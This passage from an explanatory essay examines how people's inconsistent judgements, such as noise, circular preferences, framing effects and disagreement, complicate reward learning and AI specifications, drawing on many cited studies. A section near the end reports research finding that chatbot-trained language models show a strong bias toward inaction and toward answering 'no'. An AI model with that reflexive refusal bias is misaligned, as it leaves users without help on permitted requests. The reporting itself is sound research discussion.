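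Their solution is to ask about each option separately, using two thresholds. Suppose "acceptable" means a value of at least 0 and "good" means a value of at least 1. If 84% of people call the cupboard acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is 1 and the spread is 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. Reward models that Fang and colleagues trained with such labels did better on four datasets with diverging preferences. However, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Even a correct spread would not show whether people disagreed or answered carelessly.

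Developers also cannot recover the divided groups from pairs alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey of preference learning, states as a proposition a result by Qin and colleagues that, when annotators have different preferences, finite data from pairwise comparisons cannot identify how those preferences are distributed. Identifying that distribution requires rankings of three or more options.

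### Verdicts that don't fit on one scale

Some confident and careful verdicts still don't fit a single score. A resident might prefer the cupboard to the shelf because it is safer, the shelf to a basket because it is neater, and the basket to the cupboard because a child can reach it. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. If each of her preferences holds 75% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts a 50% chance for every pair, as if she were indifferent.

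The resident might also say that she can't compare the options at all. In the 2017 method, an "equally good" verdict counted as half a vote for each clip, and the database left out pairs that people found incomparable. The reward model still scored both clips, as if people had compared them. This probably does little harm when the task is a backflip, but it matters more when a resident can't weigh a child's safety against the child's independence, because the robot will act on a trade-off she declined to make.

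*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes this as a reason to limit reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. For more general assistants, it proposes normative standards that suit the assistant's social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. These standards would be closer to a professional code than to a set of scores. A good assistant might sometimes refuse what its user prefers, as a good accountant would.

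### Giving a model written rules

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are standards of this general type written in ordinary language, though the companies wrote them. The input is a text plus a model that can interpret it, and the output is a verdict on a response or a change in how the model behaves. During training, a model can compare responses with the rules and give verdicts that people would otherwise have given. The rule "don't hurt anyone" covers the grandmother in the armchair without mentioning her, and a person can read it far more easily than a formula in temporal logic.

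A language model will also produce an interpretation when two rules conflict, even if the people who wrote them never decided which should win. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They sampled 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors asked for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing would definitely halve IT costs.

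The researchers also generated versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied subset of 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

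Models from different companies might disagree only because their developers want different things, so a better test of the rules is whether models trained on the same text can comply with it. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which was then the only detailed public document of its kind. All five answers failed in 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, and in 5.1% of a sample where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with each other. When five different answers all break the rules, it is more likely that no answer would have satisfied them.

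Some of these failures did involve conflicting rules. The Model Spec required models to assume that users had good intentions, but it also restricted dangerous information, so for some requests about risky subjects, both helping and refusing broke a rule. In other cases the wording was open to interpretation. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges found that both had failed to "assume an objective point of view", and it is unclear what answer would have met this standard.

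The scenarios were designed to be difficult, so these percentages don't estimate how often the rules fail in ordinary use. Answers counted as failures if the judges found them either "ambiguous" or "non-compliant". Some failures may have come from training that didn't work rather than from a flaw in the text. OpenAI may have removed particular conflicts in later versions of the Model Spec.

Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same answers by the same rules, but pairs of them agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. Their kappa was 0.42, which the researchers describe as moderate. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of the answers and o3 in 35.5%. None of the three was consistently stricter, and the researchers attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the rules. Replacing a person with a model that applies written rules therefore doesn't remove all the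 inconsistency, at least in difficult cases.

A user asked an OpenAI model for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 rated the answer acceptable because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a breach of the requirement to be factually accurate because it left out two well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find rules that need clearer definitions or more examples. A new sentence in the Model Spec could settle whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy, but someone at OpenAI would first have to decide whether it does.

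## The same person asked the same question twice

The same person might judge an omission to be an inaccuracy one week and not the next. Dalrymple complained of this when he said that an individual's judgements are inconsistent.

Suppose the robot asks a resident every morning whether the toys belong in the cupboard or on the shelf. If her answers vary, she may be answering carelessly, she may have changed her mind, or she may have no preference. Repeating one question won't reveal circular preferences like the ones described earlier, over a cupboard, a shelf and a basket, because someone who has them can give the same answer to each question every day.

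| What lies behind her answers | Six mornings: cupboard (C) or shelf (S) | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: she prefers the cupboard but sometimes answers carelessly | C C S C C C | Show her both answers and ask whether one was a mistake |
| A considered change of mind | S S S C C C | Ask again in a month, and ask what changed |
| Indifference | C S S C S C | Improve the shelf slightly. If she was indifferent, she should now choose it every time |
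| A circle | C C C C C C | Ask about the basket too |

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Some of the most direct measurements come from research on using people's moral judgements to guide AI. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The results cover the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

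When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, individuals chose their own usual patient 99.0% to 99.6% of the time. In one of the three controversial pairs, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The first patient got 53% of all answers, and individuals chose their usual patient 86% of the time. In the other two controversial pairs, they did so 86% and 88% of the time.

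These figures understate how inconsistent people are, because they count only departures from a person's usual answer. Someone who chooses the same patient 86% of the time will give different answers about 24% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. Participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back in under 2% of cases, so misclicks can't explain much. They also took longer over answers that broke their usual pattern. For the pair just described, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. Answers varied most when a participant's other choices implied almost equal priority for the two patients. That looks more like indifference or a hard decision than haste.

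Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Much of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to so few answers, since even models of a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule agreed only 88.6% of the time. The models of different people were also fitted to all of each person's sessions rather than just one, which favours them in the comparison.

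*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with up to five sessions. Its analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when there were more trade-offs. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants switched sides.

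Agreement between models was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation −0.12). This suggests a little drift, because noise alone shouldn't depend on the time between sessions. The participants with the steadiest answers also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or got tired and stopped reading the rest. Keswani and colleagues concluded that it is hard to tell which from choices alone, even over several sessions.

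All of these participants were lay people deciding about imaginary patients over days or weeks. Doctors with real patients might be steadier, and anyone might change more over several years.

### Rating the same AI answer again

Researchers know less about how consistently people rate AI outputs, because developers seldom ask the same rater about the same output twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small exception. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Switching to "about the same" counted as a change.

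Agreement was 74% when the original verdict was "much better" and 59% when it was "slightly better". We would expect this gap if weak preferences are close to indifference, though samples this small could also produce it by chance. The researchers responded by testing their reward models only on the "much better" comparisons.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 20% of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 points. Another gave 87 and then 54 points to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced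 the first time and evasive the second.

Ghafouri and colleagues call the ratings of the greeting a non-attitude, meaning that the person had no preference to report and answered because the task required it. They selected 44 sets of inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes. Because of that selection, the result doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. A non-attitude differs from indifference because an indifferent person has compared the options and would be happy with either.

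People seem to answer more consistently when the question is closer to a matter of fact. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to judge how similar two AI answers were, then judged some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point.

A person's second verdict can also be better than their first. When raters in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reviewed their own marks on machine translations, the main benefit was finding errors they had missed. A simple measure of consistency would treat those corrections as inconsistency.

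A model judge can also give a different verdict when it is run again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) describes running several model judges three times on the same material. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Newer models may do better.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The resident with the circular preferences has no best option. Wherever the robot puts the toys, she would rather have them somewhere else. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that no individual has such preferences, because they would make it impossible to align a model with even one person.

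A trader could also exploit her. Suppose she starts with the shelf and pays a pound to swap it for the cupboard, another to swap the cupboard for the basket, and a third to swap the basket for the shelf. She prefers what she gets in every trade, but she ends up back with the shelf and three pounds poorer. A real person would probably notice and stop. A robot that moved the toys whenever she preferred the new place could carry them round the room indefinitely, even if nobody meant to exploit her.

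The psychologist Amos Tversky reported circles of this kind in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people a series of gambles in which the prize got slightly smaller at each step and the chance of winning slightly higher. When some participants compared neighbouring gambles, they chose the larger prize because the chances looked almost the same. When they compared the first and last gambles, the difference in chances was obvious, and they chose the better chance. Tversky had selected participants who leaned towards this pattern in a preliminary session, so his experiment shows that circles happen but not how common they are.

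Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober replied in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that most data of this kind fit people whose preferences are always in a consistent order, but whose order varies over time. For example, suppose the resident wakes up with one of these rankings, each on a third of days:

- cupboard, shelf, basket
- shelf, basket, cupboard
- basket, cupboard, shelf

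Her preferences are consistent on any given day. Over a month, however, she prefers the cupboard to the shelf on two days in three, the shelf to the basket on two days in three, and the basket to the cupboard on two days in three. Taking her most common answer to each comparison therefore produces circular preferences, which she didn't hold on any single day.

Researchers can test this explanation, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a circle. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives the resulting condition for any three options:

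P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The resident's rankings give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just passes. If each preference in the circle held 75% of the time, the total would be 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25, and no mixture of rankings could explain her answers.

Noise can produce circles too. *Measurements of Rationality* lists the six consistent ways to answer three such questions, out of eight possible ways, so someone who answered at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time. Someone with a firm ranking who made mistakes on 10% of answers would produce one 9% of the time.

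Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a study of brain activity, object that the study's measure of intransitivity had no basis in a model of how people choose. The review *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites Regenwetter's work as evidence that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce. People's choices can also vary without forming circles. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to part of the frontal lobe chose between each pair of five items 15 times, and their choices varied but still fitted consistent rankings. Language models may be similar, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a mixture of coherent rankings may explain their apparent circles.

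Some researchers think the circles are real. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who concluded that the cycles they observed "reflect latent intransitive preference rather than noisy implementation of transitive preferences". Passing Regenwetter's test also doesn't prove that someone's rankings are consistent. With three options, two-thirds of all possible combinations of percentages pass, though the test gets stricter with more options. Still, true circles seem much less common than ordinary wavering.

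### Defending an answer you never gave

People can give convincing reasons for answers they never gave, so asking for their reasons may not reliably distinguish a considered change of mind from a slip. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some statements were general principles and others concerned current controversies, such as government surveillance of email.

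The questionnaire was rigged to reverse the meaning of some answers. The original statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper that came off when participants folded the page back, revealing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to conduct surveillance now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to conduct it. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two reversed ones.

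Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed reversals more often when their original rating was more extreme, but they still missed 31% of them when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice.

This doesn't show that the participants had no stable values. Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that half of Swedes have no real attitudes about the most visible moral issues of the day. The experiment also never asked participants to rate the original statements again. Someone might go along with a form because she trusts that she has just filled it in, yet give her original answer if she started afresh. But accepting a false record can itself change what people want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations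 in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes earlier findings that people began to like the rejected option more within seconds of such a swap.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried a similar trick on 50 people rating AI answers. After they chose the better of two answers, Wu sometimes showed them the other one as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to detect 91% of 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate".

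The page didn't show the two answers side by side, which made the swap hard to notice. Rating platforms don't normally swap people's choices, so 91% is not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong. The result matters more for a system that reminds people of their past verdicts. If a household robot wrongly tells a resident that she allowed the toy box on the stairs, she may well give reasons for having allowed it.

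### Which kinds of inconsistency do damage

Indifference is the least troubling reason for a person to answer the same question differently, as long as nobody else has a stake in the answer. Boerstler and colleagues point out that when a judge is indifferent between two kidney patients, the patients still care which of them is chosen.

A considered change of mind harms a system that relies on old verdicts, including a reward model trained on them, but not one that keeps asking people. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable participants, predictions got significantly worse over time in three of four such tests. Developers often can't tell whether to update the model or ignore the new answers.

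Noise is tolerable when mistakes do little harm and people can correct them. Even in the easiest kidney cases, people departed from their usual answer 0.4% to 1% of the time. That is good enough for choosing a shelf, but far short of the 0.999999 standard suggested earlier for a robot that mustn't injure anyone. Averaging verdicts helps if errors are equally likely in either direction. However, in a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

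Truly circular preferences would be the most serious problem for direct reference, because asking the resident the same questions more often can't identify a best option. She would have to resolve the conflict herself, perhaps by deciding that keeping toys out of a toddler's reach matters more than neatness or convenience. An engineer writing a formal specification would need the same decision from her.

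## The same choice described in different ways

The resident can contradict herself even if she never wavers and her preferences aren't circular. Suppose the robot's maker tells her that the arm completes 998 of every 1,000 movements without hitting anyone, and she approves it. She might have refused if the maker had told her that the arm hits someone in two of every 1,000. This is the last inconsistency Dalrymple listed, in which people give different verdicts on scenarios that should be equivalent.

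Psychologists call it a framing effect when people judge the same facts differently because the description has changed. This violates description invariance, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on how they are described. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) ranked this principle above the rule against circular preferences. Some theorists had given up that rule, but all of them had accepted invariance. Tversky and Kahneman counted two descriptions as the same problem if the person choosing would see them that way on reflection.

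### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

The best-known example is from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between programmes A and B, and another of 155 chose between C and D.

| Programme | What the students read | Expected result | Share choosing it |
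|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 200 live, 400 die | 72% |
| B | A 1/3 chance of saving all 600, a 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 1/3 × 600 = 200 live, 400 die | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 200 live, 400 die | 22% |
| D | A 1/3 chance that nobody dies, a 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 2/3 × 600 = 400 die, 200 live | 78% |

It's reasonable to prefer either the certain result or the gamble. But A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D.

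Suppose a function V gives a value to each prospect. Call the certain result x and the gamble y. Preferring A to B requires V(x) > V(y), and preferring D to C requires V(y) > V(x), so no function can produce both preferences. Giving each student a different function does not help, because the same share of students would then choose the certain result under either description, and the actual shares were 72% and 22%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have changed their choice with the wording.

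All four programmes have the same expected number of deaths, so a student who cared only about that number would have no preference and could let the wording decide without being inconsistent.

A function can reproduce these verdicts if its input is the description instead of the outcome, as it is for a reward model that scores text. Such a model could learn to prefer A to B and D to C, and it would look accurate when developers tested it on more verdicts of the same kind. The formal specifications described earlier take a policy and a world model as input, so the wording of a description can't change their results. However, somebody still has to choose the acceptable level of risk, and the resident's answer about the robot's arm depends on whether she hears about the 998 movements or the other two.

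Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording can shift, and each further life gained or lost matters less to them than the one before. To see how this reverses the choice, suppose someone feels a number of lives as its square root:

- 200 saved for certain: √200 ≈ 14.1
- a 1/3 chance of saving 600: 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2
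- 400 deaths for certain: −√400 = −20
- a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths: −2/3 × √600 ≈ −16.3

The certain result wins when this person counts lives saved, and the gamble wins when they count deaths. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

Medical training doesn't seem to protect people from being swayed by how a choice is described. In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people compared surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Surgery carried a 10% risk of death during or soon after the operation but gave better odds of being alive after five years. When the figures showed how many patients survived, 18% of people favoured radiation, compared with 44% when the same figures showed how many died. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

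The disease problem also replicated in a large study. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated it and 12 other psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States. Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, including the disease problem. But participants in all 36 samples read the same story. In a commentary on the project, *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer urged researchers to use several versions of a scenario, since the size of an effect can vary from one to another. The replication is therefore good evidence that this effect is real, but weaker evidence about how much framing matters for a household robot.

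### Order, wording and scale

The order of questions can also affect moral judgements, even those of professional philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect. This matters for formal specifications as well, because philosophers might help to write them.

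In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers on trolley problems and a version of the disease problem. Philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics to the order and framing of the cases. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't help, nor did self-reported expertise on the issue.

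Small changes in the wording or order of questions can have similar effects. Klein and colleagues also repeated a study from 1941 in which 62% of Americans said that the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said that it should forbid them. In another study they repeated, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters if they had first been asked whether communist countries should admit American ones. Both effects held up when Klein and colleagues tested them again.

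People can also give nearly the same answer about outcomes that differ enormously. In a survey by Desvousges and colleagues in the early 1990s, separate groups said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. An almost flat function could reproduce these answers, and they don't break description invariance, since the outcomes are different. But few people would agree on reflection that saving another 198,000 birds is worth only $8. Critics pointed out that the survey also described all three numbers as a small percentage of the bird population, so people may have been responding to the percentage.

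The same insensitivity would be dangerous in a judge who sets safety limits. A resident who hears about only one robot may accept a one in 10,000 chance of injury as readily as she would have accepted a one in a million chance. If she saw both figures, she would probably notice that one was 100 times the other.

Christopher Hsee showed that seeing options together can reverse a preference. In *Less Is Better* (1998), people who saw only a dinner set of 24 intact pieces valued it at about $33 on average. Others saw only a larger set, which had the same 24 pieces plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken. They valued it at about $23, even though it had seven more usable pieces. People who saw both sets valued the larger one slightly more, at about $32 compared with $30. Without a comparison, it is hard to judge whether 24 pieces is a lot, but easy to see that some pieces are broken.

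### Whether the descriptions really match

The psychologist David Mandel objected that the two versions of the disease problem may not mean the same thing. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". More than 200 people might then be saved under programme A, and more than 400 might die under programme C, so it would make sense to choose A and reject C.

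Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of his participants chose the certain result when it was described as lives saved and 26% when it was described as deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap was smaller, but with only about 38 people per group, the reduction was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong effect. They also report that when their colleague Uri Simonsohn ran the experiment with "exactly" in his classes, with 250 students over two years, 63% chose to save 200 lives for certain and 25% chose to let 400 people die. Mandel's reading may explain some answers, but not most of the effect.

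The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a different objection in *Rational Framing Effects* (2022). He argues that people can be rational to value an act differently under two descriptions, even when they know that both refer to the same act. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess's will than fail his people, and he would rather fail his people than murder his daughter. But following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Each description draws attention to reasons that the other leaves out, and no neutral description captures them all.

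This is plausible for hard conflicts of value, and perhaps for the question about reporters, where the earlier question reminds people that they care about equal treatment. But it's a poor defence of the students' answers, because anyone who knows that 200 of 600 people will live can work out that 400 will die, and neither description adds a reason to choose differently.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments survives all these objections, including the one about indifference. It asked 150 people to make two choices at once:

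- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) took the certain gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens, but only 3% chose that combination. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined amounts to another group of 86 people, all of them chose the better combination.

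People who get these choices wrong would themselves call them mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman report that people were very surprised to learn the combined result of two choices that had each seemed reasonable. Valuing the smaller dinner set more is nearly as clear a mistake, since the owner of the larger set can throw away the broken saucers.

### Who decides what counts as equivalent

Other pairs of scenarios are equivalent only to people with particular values. Suppose the robot asks a resident whether it may put a toy box on the stairs. On another day, a child has left the box there, and the robot asks whether it may leave the box where it is. The box is on the same step in both cases, and somebody is equally likely to trip. If only the risk of injury matters, the resident should give the same answer both times. If she thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, she can consistently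 refuse the first request and allow the second.

Anyone who calls her answers mistaken is therefore taking a side in a moral dispute. Tversky and Kahneman's definition leaves that decision to the person choosing, but then someone has to ask her what matters, and her answer may also depend on how the question is worded.

A formal specification has to settle the same issue. If its outcomes include only injuries, the two toy boxes are equivalent. If they also include who put the box on the stairs, the outcomes differ, and a function can assign them different values. An engineer could go further and treat "400 people die, in a programme described by its deaths" as a separate outcome. A function could then reproduce every framing effect in the disease problem, but the demand for consistency would no longer rule anything out. To prevent this, somebody has to decide which differences should count.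 Most people would exclude the wording on a questionnaire, but they disagree about the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

Dalrymple's complaint is strongest when people recognise their own mistakes, as they do with the gambles, and weaker when a developer has decided for them that two cases are the same.

### Ratings and rankings that disagree

Developers who collect human feedback face a version of Hsee's problem, because a rater can score each answer separately or compare two answers side by side. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and comparisons for the same AI answers, from people and from an AI judge. The two methods could imply contradictory preferences in about 60% of the data.

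Ties make this figure harder to interpret. In a sample of 500 comparisons, people called the two answers equal 30.9% of the time when they compared them directly, but gave them equal ratings 40.8% of the time when they rated them separately. A resident who gives both the cupboard and the shelf six out of seven, then picks the cupboard when she sees them together, may only have needed a finer scale. It is more troubling if she gives the shelf six and the cupboard five, then picks the cupboard. When the ratings favoured one answer, the direct comparison agreed more often than not. But Bansal and colleagues found from people's written explanations that they sometimes preferred different things under the two methods.

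Neither method is right in general. A comparison helps people judge features that mean little alone, such as the number of pieces in a dinner set. But it can also draw attention to differences that won't matter afterwards, because the resident will live with only one arrangement of toys. The developer's choice between ratings and rankings partly determines which of the resident's preferences the reward model will learn.

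Later work with language models suggests that some of these conflicts come from the form of the question. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had models rate the options in moral dilemmas, choose between them in many balanced wordings, and state a decision in their own words. The decisions in their own words correlated closely with both their ratings and their choices averaged across wordings (median 0.87 for each). People may differ from models, and asking a person the same question in dozens of ways would be tedious and would probably change their answers.

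### Whether a model judges more consistently

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models were less consistent judges than people, even though a model doesn't get tired and can answer each version of a question without remembering the others. They compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 problems. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and 13 of the problems were moral dilemmas. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group.

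In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger bias towards doing nothing (omission bias) than people did. A similar pattern appeared in the group problems. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before.

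Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip if the user asked about staying in a meeting instead of leaving it. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this kind of rewording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases. The version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot showed them, but a version trained only to predict text and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases. A likely reason is that a rater sees only one question and one answer. The rater may find "No, don't leave the meeting" sensible without learning that the model would also have said "No, don't stay". Chatbot training involves more than human ratings, though,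 so the comparison doesn't show that the ratings caused the biases.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. The first version asks whether the driver should have a friend put it down, and the second asks whether the driver should stop a friend who is about to do so. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first case and lets it die in the second. Across eight models, the rate of answering "no" to both versions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate. In Llama 3.1, for example, the rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion.

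These rates are higher than a random set of dilemmas would produce, because Lee and colleagues chose cases on which AI personas representing different ethical theories disagreed. The average was 30% on the chosen cases and 17% on random samples from their full pool. A model with a low rate can also have the opposite bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended intervening in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced the double refusals on average, while asking them to answer first and then argue against their answer increased them.

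The toy-box problem applies here too. Someone who thinks the driver shouldn't give orders about the deer either way could answer "no" twice and be consistent. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that action is better than inaction, but they still count answering "no" twice as a bias.

A model is harder to defend if it says "no" both when asked whether it approves of a course of action and when asked whether it opposes it. Huang tested for this with 20 dilemmas and ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. The form of the question measurably biased all 23 model configurations. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale where 0 means no net effect and −1 means answering "no" to everything. Switching reasoning on moved its score 0.70 closer to zero.

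GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, appeared nearly unbiased on the same test, scoring −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for which verdict. Luna now showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stood for it, which a developer who only reversed the question would have missed.

Labels alone can change a model's moral verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier test of six cognitive biases in models that judge other models' answers, which found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. *DeFrame* (2026) compared positive and negative wordings of questions about social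 groups and found that the gap between the two was generally smaller in larger models, but not in every setting.

Consistency alone would not make a model a good judge. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue, as their title puts it, that *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. For example, a model that approved everything the robot proposed, however it was described, would show no framing effects but would still approve bad proposals.

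Most usefully, Huang found that the models largely avoided these biases when they stated a decision in their own words and a second model recorded it. Recording models from two companies matched on 99.3% of the decisions and never recorded opposite ones. But Huang varied only how the models answered, not the stories. A model that answers in its own words could still choose programme A after reading about 200 people saved, and programme D after reading about 400 deaths.

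## Disagreement between people

Two residents can each give the same answer every time, however the robot words its question, and still disagree with each other. Whether their disagreement is a fault in informal judgement depends on its cause, though Dalrymple counted it as one when he called informal judgement inconsistent across people.

Suppose the robot asks whether it may leave the toy box on the stairs overnight. One resident says yes because she doesn't know that her father, who has poor eyesight, is coming to stay. When she hears about the visit, she changes her answer to no. Her husband knows about the visit but still says yes because he wants the children to learn to clear up after themselves. More information won't change his answer, because he weighs the risk against something she cares about less. Her first answer was a mistake, but to call his a mistake, somebody would have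 to show that his values are wrong.

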